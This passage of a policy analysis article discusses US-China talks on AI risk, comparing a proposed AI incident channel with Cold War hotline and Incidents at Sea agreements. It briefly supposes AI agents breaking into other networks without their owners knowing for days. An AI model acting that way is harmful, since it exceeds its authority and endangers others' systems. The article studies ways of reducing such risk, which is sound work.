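Few American specialists expect the talks to lead to limits on AI soon. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, formerly of the National Security Council, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that current relations allow. China is behind, but near enough to believe it can catch up. Chan considers "some kind of arms control treaty" very unlikely for the foreseeable future, but says Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to approve talks. If both are right, the opportunity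 for talks depends partly on the American lead, which both countries are trying to change.

Sam Bresnick of CSET thinks the most realistic aim is for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends starting with a short list of technical problems on which each side can share tools, and leaving red lines and restrictions on releasing models until the two governments have rebuilt some trust. It also recommends keeping any talks on export controls separate. The September session took place inside the trade negotiations, so a dispute over chips or tariffs could easily interrupt further AI talks.

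The White House has set a firmer limit. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Exchanging warnings would fit within that limit, but Liu's levels probably would not if they obliged American companies to suspend their models. Gilad Abiri, who wrote the Caixin article, nevertheless argues that the next subject should be what developers must do before releasing a system. Such requirements would address the cause of some accidents, but not of those that happen during testing.

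In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren make a more practical proposal for regular meetings with a narrow scope, drawing on the talks that the American and Chinese armed forces have held since 1998 about encounters at sea and in the air. Those talks show that the two countries can keep such an arrangement going for years. But China cancelled a meeting in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and the talks did not resume until 2024. In February 2023 Beijing also declined a call from the American defence secretary just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. An AI channel could likewise be unavailable when both sides need it most if one side closes it in protest.

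### The hotline and the rules at sea

During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took almost 12 hours to reach Kennedy in full. The US and Soviet governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct link, which opened that August. It used teleprinters, not the red telephone many people imagine. Written messages gave both leaders time to think, and having each side write in its own language reduced the risk of mistranslation.

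In June 1967, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson sent aircraft to its aid and used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why they were flying. Washington would need to give a similar assurance in the Fujian case, but Johnson knew what his own planes were doing. Two days later, Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance. Leaders can use a hotline to make threats as well as to reassure, but they can't be sure the other side will accept either.

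In 1971 the two governments went further and promised to tell each other at once about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and raise the risk of nuclear war. That agreement is closer to the proposed AI channel than the hotline was, because it specified what a government had to report. But a nuclear explosion is easier to notice than a break-in by an AI agent, whose owner may not know for days that it has entered someone else's network.

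The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 set rules for ships' conduct rather than for emergencies. American and Soviet ships had been following and obstructing each other, and in 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. The navies agreed to keep their distance, signal their manoeuvres and not simulate attacks by aiming weapons at each other. They also agreed to discuss incidents every year, which let officers resolve complaints without involving their leaders. By the 1980s, American officials reported that serious incidents were much rarer.

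An AI version might ban tests of hacking agents on computers connected to the internet, or require agents to carry a mark identifying their operator, much as warships fly a flag. Such rules would do more than a hotline because they could prevent some accidents, and they would burden developers relatively little. But neither government can see most tests in the other's laboratories, so violations would be harder to detect than at sea, where a captain can see another ship break the rules.

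The agreement did little to restrain ships that their governments had sent to confront each other. In February 1988 two American warships sailed through Soviet-claimed waters in the Black Sea to assert their right to be there. Two Soviet ships deliberately bumped them, though neither side had misunderstood the other.

If the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, better communication won't stop it. Even in an assurance game, a country that says a break-in was an accident doesn't show that it will stop building more powerful systems. Those systems may also cause more accidents. If a channel halves the chance that an incident leads to conflict, but racing doubles the number of incidents, the overall risk stays about the same.

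Reporting accidents could speed up the race by raising Tan's saviour premium, the extra reason a player has to deploy first when it thinks its own system is safer. In the earlier example, if a Chinese accident report lowered Washington's estimate of the safety of China's AGI from 0.4 to 0.3, the premium would rise from 20 to 30. The effect would be smaller if both sides reported their accidents, since each would then have less reason to think it was more careful than the other.

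The Soviet Union and the United States used separate agreements for these problems. The day after their navies agreed on rules at sea, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed agreements limiting missile defences and the number of long-range missile launchers, which satellites could count. Trump has agreed to a channel for AI accidents but has refused to negotiate limits on AI.
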